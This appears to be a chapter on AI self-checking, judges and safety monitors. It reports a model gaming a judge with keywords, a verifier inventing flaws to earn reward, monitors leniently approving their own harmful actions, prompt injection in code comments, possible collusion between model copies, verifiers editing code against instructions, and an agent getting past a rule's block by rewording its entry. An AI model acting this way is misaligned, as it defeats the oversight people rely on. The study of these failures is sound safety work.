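Wahi's systems also show how repeatedly selecting for a judge's approval can go wrong. In one case, the rewriting model found that the judge favoured certain keywords and rewrote the agent's instructions to require them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faults. In another, a rewrite deleted the judge's scoring criteria, so the judge stopped giving scores and the program silently filled in a 3 each time. Because 3 happened to be closer to the human average, the program selected the broken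 judge as an improvement. A program should treat a missing score as a failed check.

### Training one model to answer and to check

None of the methods so far change the evaluator's weights. Developers can also train a model to check its own answers, usually with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program rewards some outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more likely.

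In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to answer problems and verify their own solutions in a single process. They had found that a general-purpose scoring model did little to help a model trained for reasoning, because it had not learned to score that kind of output. The combined training improved the two models' results on several sets of mathematics problems and let them gain from extra samples without an outside scorer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained to check their own solutions also became good at checking another model's, so they had learned more than how to recognise their own mistakes.

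*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applies the idea to mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer isn't enough. The researchers first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it more the closer its score came to the expert's. But the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score and inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy.

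They then trained a generator to write a proof and evaluate it in the same output. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. For output in the required format, the reward was

reward = 0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-score) · (quality of the self-evaluation)

Accuracy here means closeness to the verifier's score. The table gives the reward when the meta-verifier fully approves the self-evaluation.

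| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that cannot prove a theorem earns more reward by admitting it than by claiming success. But the reward depends on the verifier's score, which may be wrong. If the generator notices a flaw that the verifier missed and scores its own proof 0, its reward falls from 1.00 to 0.76. On such proofs, the reward trains the generator to miss the same flaws as the verifier.

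As the proofs became harder to grade, Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier reviewed any flaws it reported. A proof with no confirmed flaw counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure. If the verifier missed a proof's only flaw every time, the proof would be labelled correct in the training data.

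The finished model filled both roles. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians who graded the top-scoring proofs found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, it scored 118 out of 120; the highest human score was 90. Some of the paper's other scores come from DeepSeek's own verifier and are weaker evidence, because the generator was trained to get high scores from it.

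In the contests, every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and on most of the problems the model failed to solve, it identified real faults in its own work. So its approval was seldom misleading on these problems. But the three contests had only 24 problems, and the model failed to fully solve only four of them, which is too few to estimate how often it misses its own errors.

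Shao and colleagues did not measure whether the verifier's errors became less correlated with the generator's. Their training method gives no reason to expect this, because each generator started from the verifier's weights and, from the second round on, each verifier started from a model that combined both skills. Training may have made the verifier much more likely to catch the flaws it can detect, which would lower *m* in the earlier formula for repeated checks, without reducing *s*, the share of flaws it never detects.

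Training on self-selected answers can make a model's answers less varied. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, the gain from filtering fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds. Individual answers improved, but a large batch of them became less likely to include a correct one. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had rejected rare correct answers and converged on common wrong ones.

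## Monitor: judging whether the model's own actions are safe

A monitor's mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them because it judges an action that is about to happen, while a critic or an evaluator judges work that people can still change. If the billing monitor had allowed the first command, the trial would have run on live customer records.

### What a monitor reads and when it runs

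A monitor call receives a proposed action, such as a command, an email or a change to a record, and usually a policy that lists what is permitted. The builder decides what else to include, such as the history of the task, which matters when the harm comes from a sequence of steps. Copying a customer list into a temporary folder looks harmless, and so does emailing a file from that folder, but together they send the list out of the company.

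The agent's stated reasons can explain an odd-looking command, but they can also bias the monitor toward approving it. A monitor that reads "this is the test copy" may accept the statement instead of checking which database the command names.

A monitor can run before each action, after it, or once at the end of the task. Only a check before the action can prevent harm. Because every check takes time, a builder may limit checks to actions that change something. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues did this in a simulated radiology department (*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, 2026). Their agents could read patient records freely, but a safeguard ran a check each time they added an entry, asked for clarification, forwarded a document or reported that the task was complete.

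Of the 502 serious errors in the study, 55% arose when the agents reported completion, including cases where the agent had not asked a question that the case required. The other 45% arose when the agents wrote entries. A builder might easily leave the completion report unchecked because it adds no medical finding to the record.

After judging an action, the monitor can block it, ask a person or only log it. Logging doesn't stop the action, but it lets someone find a pattern later. When the monitor blocks an action, it usually gives the agent a reason so that the agent can try again. Eminovic and colleagues allowed two revisions of each blocked action.

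Most actions in ordinary use are safe, so even an accurate monitor can block more safe actions than unsafe ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are unsafe. A monitor that blocks 90% of the unsafe actions and 2% of the safe ones will block 18 unsafe actions and about 200 safe ones. A person who has to review every blocked action may start approving them without reading them, and the builder will be tempted to make the monitor more lenient.

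### The same action in two places

The easiest monitor to build is a follow-up question in the same conversation. After the agent writes a command, the program prompts the model to judge whether the command is safe. This saves compute because the model can reuse its computations on the conversation so far. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that asking in the same conversation also makes the monitor less reliable.

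They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and presented the same action in different formats:

- In the fresh-context format, a new call shows the action in the user's message and asks for a rating.
- In the previous-turn format, the action stands in the model's own earlier reply, and the user's next message asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model writes the action and rates it in a single reply.

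A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as its own. Tests for this bias keep the text the same and change only its place in the conversation, unlike tests of self-preference.

One task used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The models wrote patches (changes to the code) and rated how likely each was to be correct, and the official tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5, and ratings that put every working patch above every failing one give 1.

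The monitor's AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the question came in the message after the patch (the previous-turn format), and 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same reply (the same-turn format). Out of 100 pairs of a working and a failing patch, the monitor would therefore put about 1 in the wrong order in a fresh context, 8 in the previous-turn format, and 11 in the same-turn format. The bias raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones.

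AUROC measures only the order of the ratings. A monitor that gave every failing patch a 7 and every working patch a 9 would have an AUROC of 1, but if it accepted patches rated 6 or higher, it would accept every failing patch. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that a fresh-context monitor catches 99% of bad patches.

To test safety, Khullar and colleagues planted requests for insecure practices in code comments disguised as notes from the maintainers. Hiding instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted request, then asked the monitor whether to approve them. In one setting, self-attribution made the monitor five times as likely to approve such a patch.

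In a simulation where an office assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the same leak as its own action. Shifts in the other direction, towards a stricter rating, were five to ten times less common.

Telling the model who wrote the action had little effect. In a fresh context, a monitor's average ratings of insecure patches typically varied by no more than half a point, whether the prompt attributed the patches to the monitor, to another model or to no one. The large shifts appeared when the model had written the patch in the same conversation. Moving the action to a new call can therefore help, but removing the author's name from the prompt is unlikely to help much.

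More reasoning did not reliably help either. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent effect when they varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason as it rated insecure code. Reasoning did help in Tsui's tests of the self-correction blind spot, but those tests measured whether a model went on to reach the right answer, not how it judged an action it had already taken. A model that is good at correcting a calculation in progress may still be lenient about a finished action.

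### Why tests on fixed examples overstate the monitor

Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of actions that people or other models wrote in advance. Khullar and colleagues used patches from another model and measured an AUROC of 0.99, even when they placed the patches in the monitor's own turn. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that asking a follow-up question works as well as asking in a fresh context.

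The paper is inconsistent about which model gave these ratings. Its text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor throughout, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the change of monitor could explain part of the difference between fixed and self-written patches. A separate comparison of many pairs of models still supports the main conclusion, because the bias was strongest when the same model wrote and rated the code.

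A fixed test can even get the direction of the bias wrong. When Khullar and colleagues presented ready-made texts on ethical questions as the model's own, seven of the ten models judged them more harshly than in the neutral format. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.42 points on a ten-point scale, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.74. Some leniency appeared on ready-made computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails. A builder therefore can't correct a fixed test's results by subtracting a standard amount.

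The error matters most when the builder uses the test to set a threshold. Suppose a monitor blocks every action it rates 6 or higher for risk. In a fixed test, 90 of 100 unsafe actions get at least a 6, and 60 get at least an 8. If the monitor rates its own unsafe actions two points lower in use, it blocks only 60 of every 100 and misses 40%, although the test showed a miss rate of 10%.

Fixed examples can also be too easy. A set written by others contains many actions that the agent would never propose because it easily detects the danger. When the agent does propose an unsafe action, it has often failed to detect the danger, and a monitor with the same weights may fail too. A fresh context does not solve this problem, so the monitor still needs an on-policy test, which uses actions the agent itself proposed.

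The remedy for self-attribution bias itself is to copy the action and the relevant part of the transcript into a new call. The size of the bias in current agents is uncertain. Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on short tasks, but not on long conversations or ones that a program had compacted. They had only limited evidence on seriously harmful actions that models chose without a planted instruction. But a new call is a small expense compared with the damage from a harmful action, so a builder need not know the size of the bias before using one.

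### Rules and a model checker in a simulated hospital

The monitor that Eminovic and colleagues tested already had a fresh context. It read the proposed action, the policy and every document the agent could open, but not the agent's reasoning. It judged actions the agents had just proposed, so the results do not depend on fixed examples.

The study used 48 invented patient cases in German. 43 of them also had a second version, in which an outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Six models each worked as agents on all 91 versions under three arrangements, for a total of 1,638 runs.

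In the first arrangement, the system enforced only permissions and other routine checks. The next added 11 fixed rules, such as that a cited source must exist and belong to the right patient. The last added a model checker, Google's Gemma-4-31B, which looked for statements that the documents did not support. The main measure was the share of runs in which at least one error with potentially immediate consequences for the patient reached the record.

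| Arrangement | Runs with a serious error (95% interval) | Change from the row above (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7 to 26.2) | |
| Rules added | 16.7% (11.0 to 22.3) | −2.8 points (−6.1 to 0.5) |
| Rules and model checker | 13.2% (8.0 to 18.4) | −3.5 points (−6.3 to −0.7) |

The rules and the checker together lowered the rate by 6.2 points (interval 3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. The interval for the rules alone includes zero, so it is uncertain whether they help on their own. These averages across the six agents come from an exploratory analysis. Eminovic and colleagues had planned to analyze each agent separately, and in that analysis every interval included zero.

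In one run, the checker caught two errors because it could read the documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5, working as the agent, tried to record the investigation of a growing lung nodule as complete and quoted a sentence that was not in the report. The checker compared the quotation with the report and blocked the entry. The agent tried again with a genuine quotation, but the checker blocked that entry too because the same report recommended a biopsy. The agent's third version was correct.

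With the rules and the checker in place, only 191 of 595 blocks (32%) stopped an action that would have been an error. The agents could revise their entries, so the share of tasks they completed correctly did not fall detectably. In a hospital, each unnecessary block would still require another attempt or take up someone's time.

Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document ended in a serious error. The agents opened that document in 83% of runs, whether or not they later made a serious error, and many of their false statements cited it. They had apparently read the misleading statement and believed it. A checker that reads the same convincing document may believe it too, even if its weights and context differ from the agent's.

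Gemma-4-31B was also one of the six agents, so in its runs the checker and the agent were the same model. Eminovic and colleagues repeated those runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker. They also repeated the runs with Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, which was a different model from both checkers.

| Agent | Serious errors, rules only | With Gemma as checker | With Claude as checker | Claude minus Gemma (95% interval) |
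|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.9% | 17.7% | 15.6% | −2.1 points (−10.0 to 5.9) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.7% | 14.6% | 20.8% | +6.2 points (−1.4 to 13.9) |

Replacing the identical checker lowered the Gemma agent's errors by 2.1 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 5.9. Eminovic and colleagues found no sign of a large problem with the identical checker but could not rule one out.

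Gemma was better than Claude at checking Qwen's actions but worse than Claude at checking Gemma's own. The gap between these two results is 8.3 points, in the direction we would expect if a model is worse at checking itself. Treating the results as independent gives a 95% interval of about −3 to 19 points for the gap, so chance could also explain it. With one run per combination and 48 cases, the experiment is too small to settle whether a model is worse at checking itself.

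### Whether copies share aims

A monitor could also recognise a harmful action but allow it because the action serves an aim the monitor shares with the agent. Making the monitor more accurate would not prevent this collusion.

Drexler argues that builders can readily avoid collusion even among superintelligent systems, without limiting their intelligence. A harmful plan gets through only if every system that could expose it stays silent, and each system must predict that the others will stay silent too. The builder controls many of the conditions, including how many systems review the plan, how much their training differs, whether they can exchange messages, and whether they are rewarded for exposing faults. If 20 unrelated models each had a 90% chance of going along with a harmful plan, the chance that all 20 would do so is only about 12%.

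One reply is that very capable systems would not need to exchange messages to coordinate. Each could work out that they would all gain from silence, and that the others would reach the same conclusion. This is easiest for copies of one model, because each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. The figure of 12% does not apply to copies, since their decisions would not be independent. Drexler's argument therefore gives little support to using one model as both the agent and its only monitor.

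Seth Herd was more hopeful about copies. His 2023 proposal, *Internal independent review for language model agent*, sends each plan to the model in new calls that leave out the conversation that produced it. One call prompts the model for ways the plan could fail, and another for its worst side effect. Further calls estimate how likely these outcomes are, and ordinary code averages the estimates. If a bad outcome is too severe or too likely, the program sends the plan back for revision or asks a person.

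Herd compares this to bringing in a new person to review each plan that a committee produces. The comparison works well for bad aims that arise during a conversation. A model may arrive at a harmful goal through a long chain of reasoning, follow an instruction hidden in a web page, or begin to imitate a fictional villain because of the preceding text. A new call starts without that text, so a call trying to cause harm would have to outwit several others that had not been given the same conversation. Herd also expected the review to take little extra effort to adopt, because builders already have a reason to check whether a plan will work.

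Herd pointed out that a plan can carry persuasive wording or hidden instructions into the review. He also noted that builders will want to weaken a review that rejects too many plans, and that language models have blind spots the reviewers may share. He concluded that internal review alone would not make an agent trustworthy enough to run without supervision.

One premise of the proposal has since weakened. Herd argued that nothing directly pushes a model towards deception if the agent is not trained further with reinforcement learning, but developers now use it to train reasoning models. In a later essay, *System 2 alignment*, he warned that such training may make a model's written reasoning a poor guide to how it reaches its decisions. He recommended using a different model as the reviewer, or at least a fresh call with less context. He thought very capable copies might be able to collude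 without shared context, but he was more worried about other failures.

The later essay also notes that after a refusal, the agent carries on from the context that produced the bad plan, so an instruction to do something else may not change its course. In the radiology experiment, for example, a serious error still reached the record in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block (24%). In one of these runs, an agent relied on an older scan from elsewhere and tried to record that a patient had no blood clot in the lung, marking this as the final report. A rule blocked the entry because no final report existed. The agent then removed the word "final" and recorded that there was no clot.

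The main objection to using a copy of the model as its monitor is that a fresh context removes only what the conversation added. The copy has the same weights, so it also has any aims the model acquired in training.

Two copies of a model can have the same aim and still work against each other. If both pursue a particular outcome, such as the release of a product, the monitor has an incentive to allow a harmful step towards it. If each pursues a high score in its own role, their aims conflict, because the agent scores by finishing the task and the monitor scores by catching the agent's faults. Collusion is a natural result in the first case but not in the second. Even without a hidden goal, a model trained to finish tasks may, as a monitor, give the benefit of the doubt to an action that would finish one.

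The experiments bear on these possibilities only indirectly. Khullar and colleagues found that monitors in a fresh context were hardly more lenient when told that a patch was their own. In the radiology experiment, the safeguards blocked the Gemma agent's actions 102 times with Gemma as the checker and 55 times with Claude, which isn't what one would expect if copies were covering for each other. But neither experiment gave the models a hidden aim that approving the action would serve, so the results can't show what copies with such an aim would do.

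Self-attribution bias can look like collusion, because the monitor approves harmful actions by its own model. Khullar and colleagues found the bias in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. They concluded that this kind of failure can occur without a deliberate scheme, so finding it doesn't prove one. Having the monitor judge the action in a fresh context helps separate the explanations. If the leniency disappears, it came from the conversation. If it remains, the cause could be a shared error or a shared aim, and the monitor's verdicts alone may not show which.

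### Training copies as opponents

If training gives copies of a model the same aims, it might also be able to give them opposing ones. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model defend competing answers to a question, taking turns to make short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner. One copy's gain in reward is the other's loss, so neither benefits within the debate from hiding the other's mistakes.

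Suppose the question is whether the billing agent's command is safe. One copy claims that the command only reads customer records. The other replies that line 14 writes new totals to the database. The judge only has to check line 14, not understand the whole program. If the opponent is likely to find that line, the first copy does better without the false claim.

Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To support it, they argue from the theory of computation that, with ideal debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments can correctly answer questions far too hard to settle alone. Each debater attacks the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge follows one line of objections and replies instead of examining every possible one.

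Training copies in this way goes further than instructing one of them to object. The challenger in Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking procedure was never rewarded in training for defeating the advocate. DeepSeek's training for mathematical proofs did almost the opposite by rewarding the generator for agreeing with the verifier. Many systems described as debates only prompt copies to argue, usually in the hope of more accurate answers.

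Opposed rewards cannot supply knowledge that both copies lack. If both calculate bills as though every month has thirty days, neither will flag a January bill that is a day short. Opposed rewards do train each copy to look for faults the other has missed, but only if the judge recognises those faults when they are pointed out. Training can also reward misleading arguments if they persuade the judge.

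The contest doesn't fully remove the worry about shared aims either. Developers can set the rewards, but they can't be sure the copies will end up aiming to win. If both acquired an aim that outweighed winning, they could still cooperate. The argument that developers can prevent collusion is harder to make for debate, because there are only two participants and each can predict the other well.

In the 2018 paper's experiment, two debaters made competing claims about which handwritten digit an image showed. They revealed one pixel at a time to a judge that saw no other part of the image. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This shows that debate can help a judge who sees very little of the evidence. But every pixel was genuine, whereas two copies of a language model argue using statements that may be false, and both copies may treat the same false statement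 as true.

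## Limiting what each role can see and do

Even with one model in every role, a builder can decide what each call reads and which files it may alter. For a checker, the main choices are whether it sees the task statement, the maker's conversation, the maker's reasons and any verdict already proposed, and whether it may edit the work. Hiding any of this information removes one way the maker's mistake can mislead the checker, but it can also remove what the checker needs to notice the mistake.

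### The maker's conversation

A checker that reads the maker's draft may simply repeat what the draft claims. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested this with a procedure in which one model checks its own factual claims:

1. The model drafts an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
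3. It answers the questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the results into account. Here it drops Clinton, who was born in Chicago.

The researchers varied the third step. In one version, the model wrote the questions and answers in a single call, with the draft in its context. In the others, it answered the questions in new calls without the draft, either all together or one question per call. The model was Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. The table gives results for 56 list questions and for a set of short biographies, whose facts an automated tool checked.

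| Where the model answered its questions | Correct names per list | Wrong names per list | Share of names correct | Share of biography facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions, draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 55.9% |
| Beside the draft | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 60.8% |
| In one new call | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | not tested |
| In a new call for each question | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 63.7% |
| In a new call for each question, then an explicit comparison with the draft | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

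The model did better on both tasks when it answered without seeing the draft. It correctly answered about 70% of the questions about individual names. The final lists lost about a third of their correct names, but most of that loss occurred even when the model could see the draft, so hiding the draft caused little of it.

The largest gain on biographies came from a call that checked the draft against the separate answers for contradictions. The model therefore has to see the draft again at some point, and this seems to do less harm once the answers are final.

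The wording of a question can also reveal the claim being checked. On a second set of lists, 22% of the names were correct when separate calls answered open questions, and 19% when they answered yes/no questions that contained the claim. The difference is small and comes from only 55 lists, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether it was true or false.

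These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Llama 65B had not been trained to follow instructions and was checking short facts from memory. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026; not the Song of *Mind the Gap*) tested a newer model on longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions, with three runs per condition.

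Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported faults that are real) and recall (the share of planted errors that the review finds).

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Reviews in a fresh context reported an average of 4.5 faults, of which 1.4 were among the five planted errors. This gives a precision of 31%, a recall of 28% and an F1 of about 29%. Song calculated F1 for each artefact and averaged the results, so the F1 scores in the table differ slightly.

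| Review | What the reviewer reads | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | The artefact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single review in the same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh context with the original prompt | The prompt and the artefact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

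In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that a fresh context beat all three alternatives. In the revised version, Song withdrew the claim for the single review and for the review with the original prompt. Song had tested only the first run for significance, and the fresh context came first only in that run. Its F1 was 37.2% in the first run, then 25.0% and 23.7% in later runs. Song also excluded one run of the single review because 92% of its reported faults appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's own output. Over the remaining runs, the fresh context's lead of 1.5 points over the single review could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

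The fresh-context reviews' lead over a second review in the same session remained statistically significant (p = 0.004). Even that comparison is flawed because the fresh-context reviews were in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean, like the artefacts. Using planted errors may also understate the value of a fresh context, since the conversation may contain no argument for them, as it often would for a mistake the model made itself. Every kind of review missed over 70% of the planted errors.

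The self-attribution bias found in monitors is therefore a stronger reason to use a fresh context than this experiment is. A fresh review also uses relatively few tokens. Song estimates that it takes about 5,000, while a session that produces the work often runs past 50,000. However, the fresh reviewer lacks the record of decisions made along the way. If the billing customer had agreed during the conversation that the joining day is free, the reviewer would report the 14-day bill as a fault. The program should add such decisions to the request it sends the reviewer.

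### The task statement

In Song's experiment, reviewers who also read the original prompt did slightly worse than those who read only the artefact (p = 0.057). Many of the planted errors, such as contradictions and wrong facts, can be found without the prompt. Checkers still need it to judge whether the work does what someone asked for, so the result doesn't justify withholding it.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used seven public benchmarks to measure what happens when a judge lacks that information, varying only what the judge read. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the material the answers had to respect, the final answers were worse than the first drafts on question answering and instruction following. On instruction following, the loss grew with every round of revision. The loss persisted even when the judge saw the user's request but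 not the constraints attached to it. What the judge read mattered more than which of three judges was used, even though their prices differed 10- to 17-fold.

Feedback from an uninformed critic can therefore be worse than none. If the billing critic sees only the code, it may suggest charging every customer for a full month because that is simpler, and the reviser may comply. A critic like this needs the customer's request and every constraint in their original wording. The planner's specification is a poor substitute because it contains the planner's misreading.

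More material isn't always better, however. In the same experiments, about a tenth of the source text provided almost all of the benefit of the whole. A reference answer helped the judge on questions with a single right answer, but in news summarisation, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the source. The judge may have compared the new summary with the reference instead of reading the article. A builder can save tokens by passing on only the relevant passages, but whatever selects them determines what the checker can notice. If the maker selects them, the checker's information is no longer independent of the maker.

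A builder can also run two checks, one that reads only the work and looks for internal faults, and one that compares the work with the request. This takes an extra call, and neither study tested the combination.

### The maker's reasons

Seeing the maker's reasons can bias any checker, not only a monitor, towards approving the work. Checkers also have trouble noticing what an explanation leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave models chains of reasoning with planted contradictions, invented facts or missing steps. The models found missing steps hardest to detect, and their verdicts on the same chain varied between calls. They found 31% of the omissions when asked generally to check the reasoning and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error, with false alarms on 20% of the sound chains in both cases. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they found 90% but gave false alarms on half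 of the sound chains.

The builder cannot always hide the reasons from the checker. In a mathematical proof, the reasons are the work being checked, and an unusual design choice may look like a fault until someone explains it. In such cases the checker needs a list of what could be missing, and the builder should also measure false alarms.

Where possible, deleting the reasons is safer than adding a warning about them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on code review in which notes and earlier verdicts mainly changed how readily a model flagged code, not how well it told faulty code from sound code. In the same research, removing comments that the model couldn't verify worked better than telling it to distrust them. One of the studies found no significant effect from misleading comments, so the size of the problem probably varies with the model and the task.

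The checker should get evidence, which is different from reasons. For example, "all tests pass" is only the maker's claim, so the checker should get the test runner's log of what happened, preferably straight from the test runner.

### The proposed verdict

A second judge that can see the first judge's verdict may repeat it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect of this kind when they audited the grading in *TeamBench*, their benchmark for teams of agents. Three models judged whether 285 pieces of work met their requirements. A grading program had already marked each piece, and the models saw its verdict in only one of the test's two versions.

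The judges' agreement on Fleiss's kappa, a form of kappa for more than two judges, fell from 0.74 when they could see the verdict to 0.07, hardly above chance, when it was hidden. Gemini 3 Flash passed 14.7% of the work when it could see the verdict and 53.3% when it couldn't, although the grading program had passed only 14.4%.

The other two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, still matched the program on 82% and 83% of the pieces without seeing its verdict. By the earlier formula for expected agreement, they would have matched it on about 78% and 79% by chance, because each judge marked about nine pieces in ten as failing and the program also failed most of them. Three judges that all confirm a verdict they have read therefore add little evidence to it.

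Earlier scores can stay in a revision loop because the program may store them with the draft. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test that a builder can easily copy. The judge scores a fixed set of answers from 0 to 5, with and without a note that gives a random score and attributes it to a previous judge. If the judge is independent, its average score will be the same whatever the note says.

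If the first judge's verdict is hidden, the second judge has to do the whole job again and can't concentrate on the disputed point. Some checks are also impossible without the first verdict. DeepSeek's meta-verifier, for example, had to read the report of flaws in a proof to judge whether they were real. A builder can get the benefits of both hiding and showing the verdict by having the program record the second judge's verdict before revealing the first, then ask for a reason if the two differ.

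### Permission to edit the work

A checker that is allowed to edit the work can repair a fault instead of reporting it. This avoids sending the work back to the maker, but the repair gets no independent check because the only checker wrote it. If an evaluator of billing code changed the daily rate and then scored the code 9, it would be grading its own work. The log would also show a pass, with no sign that the maker's version had failed.

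A checker with read-only access has to send even a typo back to the maker. If it also cannot run commands, it has to rely on tests that others have run. A middle course is to give the checker a disposable copy of the work, where it can run tests without changing the original.

Many systems set these limits only in the prompt, with a sentence such as "do not modify the code". Kim and colleagues compared such prompts with limits enforced by the operating system. Each role in TeamBench runs in its own container, an isolated environment that holds only the files and tools that role may use.

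| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | Reads | No access | Reads |
| Short brief | Reads | Reads | No access |
| Files being worked on | No access | Reads and edits | Reads |
| Executor's test logs | No access | Writes | Reads |
| Commands | None | Runs | None |
| Final verdict | None | None | Writes |

No single role can read the requirements, change the work and approve it. The benchmark has 851 task templates, mostly bug reports from open-source software, and a program grades the final work.

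The comparison used 25 tasks and models from three developers. Teams whose roles were set only by prompts, with shared tools and a shared message history, passed 42.7% of 150 runs. Teams with enforced roles and separate histories passed 40.5% of 148 runs. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a real difference of several points could also go undetected with this many runs.

The roles behaved differently, however. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when only the prompt forbade it, and 72 times when enforced permissions blocked the edits. Other lapses became more common. Executors did planning work 416 times instead of 261, perhaps because they could no longer see the requirements. The share of turns that broke a role's rules hardly changed, at 6.4% and 6.2%. A third arrangement, with enforced permissions but a shared history, might have separated the effects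 of the two changes, but 48 of its 150 runs were missing and its result is inconclusive.

### What TeamBench's verifiers approved

Removing a verifier's permission to rewrite the code doesn't make it read the code more carefully. Kim and colleagues measured the quality of verifiers' verdicts in 2,025 runs, using every combination of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini in the three roles. In 1,083 of the runs, the verifier gave a verdict that they could compare with the grading program's.

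| | Verifier approved | Verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Work that passed the grading program | 285 | 20 |
| Work that failed | 384 | 394 |

The verifiers approved 384 of the 778 failing submissions, or 49.4%. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. The verifiers rejected only 6.6% of the passing submissions. A rejection was trustworthy because 95% of the rejected submissions had failed. An approval was much less reliable: 43% of the approved submissions were passing, compared with 28% of all submissions with a verdict.

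The other 942 runs had no valid verdict because of errors in the test software, timeouts or unfinished turns. Counting all of them as failing work that the verifier did not approve lowers the false-accept rate to 22.3% (384 of 1,720). This favours the verifiers, since a timeout isn't a judgement. But the lower rate is useful for a system that ships only approved work, where a missing verdict would have the same effect as a rejection.

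Kim and colleagues read the 384 false accepts and found that some verifiers approved without looking at the executor's evidence, some repeated the executor's claim to have finished, and some tried to edit the code instead of judging it. Some of these failures may come from the permissions. The verifier could not run tests, so if the executor's logs left out an important case, it had to work out the result by reading.

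People did not do obviously better under the same rules. In 11 sessions where three people filled the three roles, the verifier approved every submission, although the work passed only 60% of the grading program's checks on average. Time pressure was the most common complaint.

When Kim and colleagues removed the verifier from a team that used Gemini 3 Flash in every role, the average score (the share of checks passed) rose by 5.5 points over 155 tasks. In one task, fixing a bug in the web framework Django, the executor had written a patch that would have improved its score, but the verifier's feedback led it to add an unnecessary safeguard, which broke a test. Taking away the verifier's permission to edit does not prevent this, because the executor still changes the code in response to the verifier's comments.

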